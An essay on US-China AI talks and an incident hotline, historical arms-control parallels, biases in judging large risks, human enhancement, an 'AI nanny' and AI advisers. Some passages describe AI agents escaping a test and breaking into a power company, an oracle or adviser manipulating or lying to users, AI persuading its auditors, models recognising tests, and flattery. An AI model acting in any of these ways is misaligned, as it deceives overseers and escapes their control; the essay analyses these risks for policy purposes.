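In September, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments added a channel for AI incidents but published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but about the term it said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The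 name matters little, but the difference is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

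Trump and Xi met again on 19 November while attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi, that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

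| Subject | What the governments put in writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both: an exchange on the risks and benefits of AI | Bessent: it should include ways to test models before release |
| Incident channel | Both: a communication channel for AI-related incidents | Bessent: direct alerts about serious incidents |
| Human control of military decisions | Nothing in the statements from Shenzhen | Bessent: both presidents agreed to it |

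Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approved a machine's recommendation every few seconds would be "involved" in each decision without having time to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Inspectors would also struggle to check whether an army had kept the promise, because a software change might be enough to let a system that advises officers act alone.

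The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a hotline can correct

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up on 20 June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a telegraph circuit that carried only text, because people might misinterpret speech. Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

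In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the hotline a "limited but practical" step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". It proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

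An AI channel could likewise stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. If Washington warns Beijing at once, Chinese officials can close the breach and have less reason to retaliate. The channel would matter even more if either government adopted MAIM, because officials might then suspect sabotage whenever a data centre caught fire.

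But a government cannot report an accident it does not know about. After the Hugging Face attack ended in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have asked during that week whether Americans were responsible. American officials could honestly have said no. Once OpenAI found the connection and it became known, Beijing would have had less reason to believe their next denial.

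The 1963 hotline linked governments that controlled their own missiles, but companies run the most advanced American AI systems. A warning therefore usually has to go from a company to Washington before it can go to Beijing. California's law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and only to the state. Officials then have to decide which incidents to pass on. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks considered alerts for incidents serious enough to affect national security. Chinese officials could consider a break-in much more serious than American officials do.

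Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without them, the leaders' approval "produces a channel rather than a process". Each side also has to answer when the other calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

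A communication channel does not protect against a mistake that both countries make. If American and Chinese developers both believe that an unsafe system is safe, neither has anything to report. The channel also does not prevent defection, because a government secretly building superintelligence can use it to reassure its rival. American officials dismissed the false missile alert of 1979 after checking other sensors. They did not rely on assurances from Moscow, which could have denied a real attack too.

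### Whether talks could lead to limits

Trump objects to slowing down for both economic and strategic reasons. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and thinks rules could destroy the technology's potential. According to The Straits Times, he has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

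Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Chinese officials have described their position differently. A foreign ministry spokesman said in May that the countries should work together on both developing and governing AI. In July, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries, according to Quartz (2026). These statements support building and sharing AI, but they do not explicitly reject a slowdown. Beijing may also suspect that if both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead and American export controls would still limit China's access to advanced chips.

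Some analysts still think talks could lead to limits. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September, and suggested that they define urgent safety concerns and share research. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected them to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Negotiators cannot limit frontier models until they agree which models those are. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give both governments a reason to accept inspections, which could later support an enforceable agreement.

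Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, is more cautious. It notes that China has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, and warns that strategic competition may overshadow the talks. One of its researchers, Sun Chenghao, told the news agency AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Brookings instead lists the link to export controls among the issues that need attention. An argument about chip exports could end the talks, but any limit on training would probably require inspectors to count chips.

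Kennedy hoped the hotline would lead to broader agreements. Less than seven weeks after the two governments agreed to set it up, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty followed years of negotiation and the shock of the Cuban crisis, and the hotline did not cause it. The three countries banned the kinds of test they could detect from outside and left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be the short, fixed pause in large training runs that Bostrom suggested, since power use would help reveal a violation.

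## Better judgement through human enhancement and AI advice

Hotlines and inspections do little against honest misjudgement, so some writers want to make people less likely to misjudge. They propose raising human intelligence, putting a limited AI guardian in charge for a while, or giving decision-makers AI advisers.

### How people misjudge large risks

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected that if people destroy the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. He collected experiments on the mistakes they are likely to make. In one, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked volunteers a total of 1,000 factual questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces. For each question, the volunteers gave a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answer. About 20 of the true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426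 did. Training and feedback cut another group's misses from 34 to 19 per cent, still far above 2 per cent.

Experts do badly too. Seven well-known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven missed it.

People also take their cues from one another. In an experiment where smoke entered a room, 75 per cent of people who were alone reported it, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. An engineer worried about a new model may likewise keep quiet because her colleagues look calm, and her silence may reassure them.

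Paying people for correct answers rarely removes such errors, because nobody makes them on purpose. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that higher stakes, even human survival, would make anyone reason better.

### The experiment with the birds

He also describes scope neglect, which means caring about a problem roughly as much when it is ten or a hundred times larger. His main example comes from the aftermath of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon expected the authorities to use surveys to put a price on the damage to wildlife, and it hired researchers to test whether such surveys worked. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta about migratory waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil.

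Respondents read that wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, but that oil companies would pass on the cost. The researchers asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. (Yudkowsky's chapter describes the payment as a tax increase.) Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds. After the researchers removed unusable answers, such as protests and extreme sums, 855 remained.

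| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as respondents read it | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1 per cent | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1 per cent | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2 per cent | $88 | $25 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Households offered an average of 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds but less than 0.05 cents per bird to save 200,000.

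Nobody in the experiment saw both numbers, so nobody said that 200,000 birds were worth no more than 2,000. The percentages were also small in every version, so respondents could reasonably think the species were safe. Exxon stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced their work.

Other surveys have had different results. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, supporters of contingent valuation readily admit that researchers can get results like this one. In a study of drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, people offered more when the risk of death was greater, but only four times as much for 600 times the risk. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their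 main analysis left it unclear whether people would pay more to prevent larger ones.

The bird experiment measured the reactions of individual shoppers, so it is only indirect evidence about institutions. A transport ministry can compare two road schemes by dividing the cost of each by the number of lives it should save, but somebody has to insist on that comparison. If an agency asks one year for money to prevent a disaster that would kill ten million people, and another year for money to prevent extinction, legislators who consider the requests separately may grant much the same amount for each.

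### Raising human intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether biotechnology could produce more intelligent people. Couples who use IVF could test several embryos and choose the one with the most promising genes. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

gain = 7.5 × *i* × *r*

Here 7.5 points is the typical genetic spread among one couple's embryos, *i* is how far the best embryo usually stands above the average, in units of that spread, and *r* is the accuracy of the test, from 0 to 1. For the best of ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54, so a perfect test would add 11.5 points and a test with an accuracy of 0.3 would add about 3.5. Bostrom thought much larger gains might come from growing eggs and sperm out of embryonic stem cells and repeating the selection over many generations in the laboratory, but this was not possible with human cells when he wrote.

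More intelligent people would also build AI faster, but Bostrom expected enhancement to help more with controlling AI than with building it. He reasoned that researchers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error but may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, so control would depend more on foresight.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a halt to enhance people, who could then guide a later transition to superintelligence. They hope these people would be clever enough to recognise in advance that an alignment plan would fail.

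Selecting embryos would take a generation. A child born in 2028 might just be starting work as a researcher in 2053, at 25. MIRI's proposed halt might last that long, but a pause of a few months or years would not. Enhancing adults could be quicker. Brain implants already help some paralysed people to communicate, but restoring a lost ability is very different from improving a healthy scientist's judgement. Any treatment would also need years of trials, since a side effect could disable the researchers everyone was relying on.

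Intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which students who knew more about politics were more biased in weighing arguments about gun control and affirmative action, because they could think of more objections to views they disliked. He warns that learning about biases can also make people more biased if they look for them only in their opponents. Enhanced researchers might therefore become better at defending a bad plan. Whoever ran an enhancement programme could also select for loyalty, and voters could not reverse that choice at the next election.

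### An AI nanny

In 2012, Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who works on AGI, proposed a different way to gain time. His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people but not a superintelligence, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and help to end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

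Goertzel's guardian would not take bribes, tire of inspections or defect to gain a lead, all human failures that weaken treaties. It also seems easier to build than a fully aligned superintelligence, because it only has to keep the world stable for a limited time, not work out the best possible future.

Critics object that building an AI nanny safely would require solving much of the alignment problem that it is supposed to give people time to solve. The nanny would have to judge which research was dangerous and predict what most people would oppose. It would have to accept correction from people with good reasons but resist people who wanted to misuse it. It would also have to give up power on time. If its designers got any of these wrong, they would have given a misaligned system the means to stop anyone from replacing it.

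Timing is also a problem, because a system able to police the world would itself be close to AGI, and developers could not finish it until the danger had nearly arrived. A more modest system that only flagged suspicious computer code for treaty inspectors could be useful sooner, and people could check its work and ignore it when it was wrong.

### What AI advisers could do

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could improve decisions well before superintelligence exists. AI advisers could predict the effects of a policy, check claims and arguments as people make them, and suggest better regulations. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

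AI might also help rivals negotiate. Suppose the United States would accept a pause of up to nine months and China wants one of at least six, but each hides its limit for fear of weakening its position. Two AI delegates could compare the limits, propose a pause of seven or eight months, and erase everything except the agreement. But both governments would have to be sure that neither delegate had kept a copy or favoured the side that built it.

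Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to test. Expert forecasters still did better than the best language models when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test they cite, gives each forecaster a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for difficulty. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap may already have closed.

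If an AI had a good record of forecasting questions that were resolved within months, that would be a reason to consult it about next year's chip exports. The same record would be weaker evidence that it can predict whether a new system will seize power, because there are no past cases on which to score such predictions. A misaligned adviser could also answer many ordinary questions honestly and still lie about a critical one.

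In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, might choose its answers to manipulate the people using it. They could compare the answers of several oracles, but this might not prevent manipulation. Even an honest oracle would give great power to whoever was allowed to question it.

### Advisers that persuade too well

A decision-maker can reject bad advice only if she can recognise it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human debaters included four world champions, and the best performers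 could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

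The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

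Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use such skills on the people who audit it. Their experiments do not show that it would succeed. The participants were volunteers chatting with strangers, while an auditor can read documents for weeks and ask colleagues for help. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. But an official could approve a dangerous launch before the effect faded.

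An agency could reduce the risk by limiting an AI adviser to short written answers and having someone check its claims before the decision-maker reads them. Slowing the AI down would not make it harmless, since the slowed version was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Who chooses the adviser

The companies that would supply AI advisers are mostly the ones that governments need to regulate. A model might advise an official on whether its own developer should pause. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the models, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

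MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest models because users will prefer them. That holds for mistakes that users notice, but people also like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Politicians may also prefer advice that flatters them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty and shared ideology.

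Independent testers could check an AI adviser for flattery by asking it the same question twice, once posing as a supporter of a pause and once as an opponent. If its risk estimate changed with the questioner's opinion, the adviser would be unreliable. Testers would find it harder to expose a model that recognised the test or consistently favoured its developer.

Shared advice can also make everyone wrong at once. Suppose nine governments must judge whether an unsafe system is safe. Each has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting it wrong without advice, while an AI adviser has a 5 per cent chance.

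| Rule for launching | Chance of a mistaken launch if each government judges alone | Chance if all follow one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Any government can launch | 87% | 5% |
| A majority must agree | 2% | 5% |

A shared adviser would greatly weaken the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. But where governments already vote, it could make the decision worse even if it were four times as accurate as any of them, because they would tend to share its errors instead of making separate ones that the vote could cancel out. Using advisers from different companies would help only if their errors differed, and they may not, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Officials could easily preserve some independence by writing down their own estimates before seeing the adviser's.
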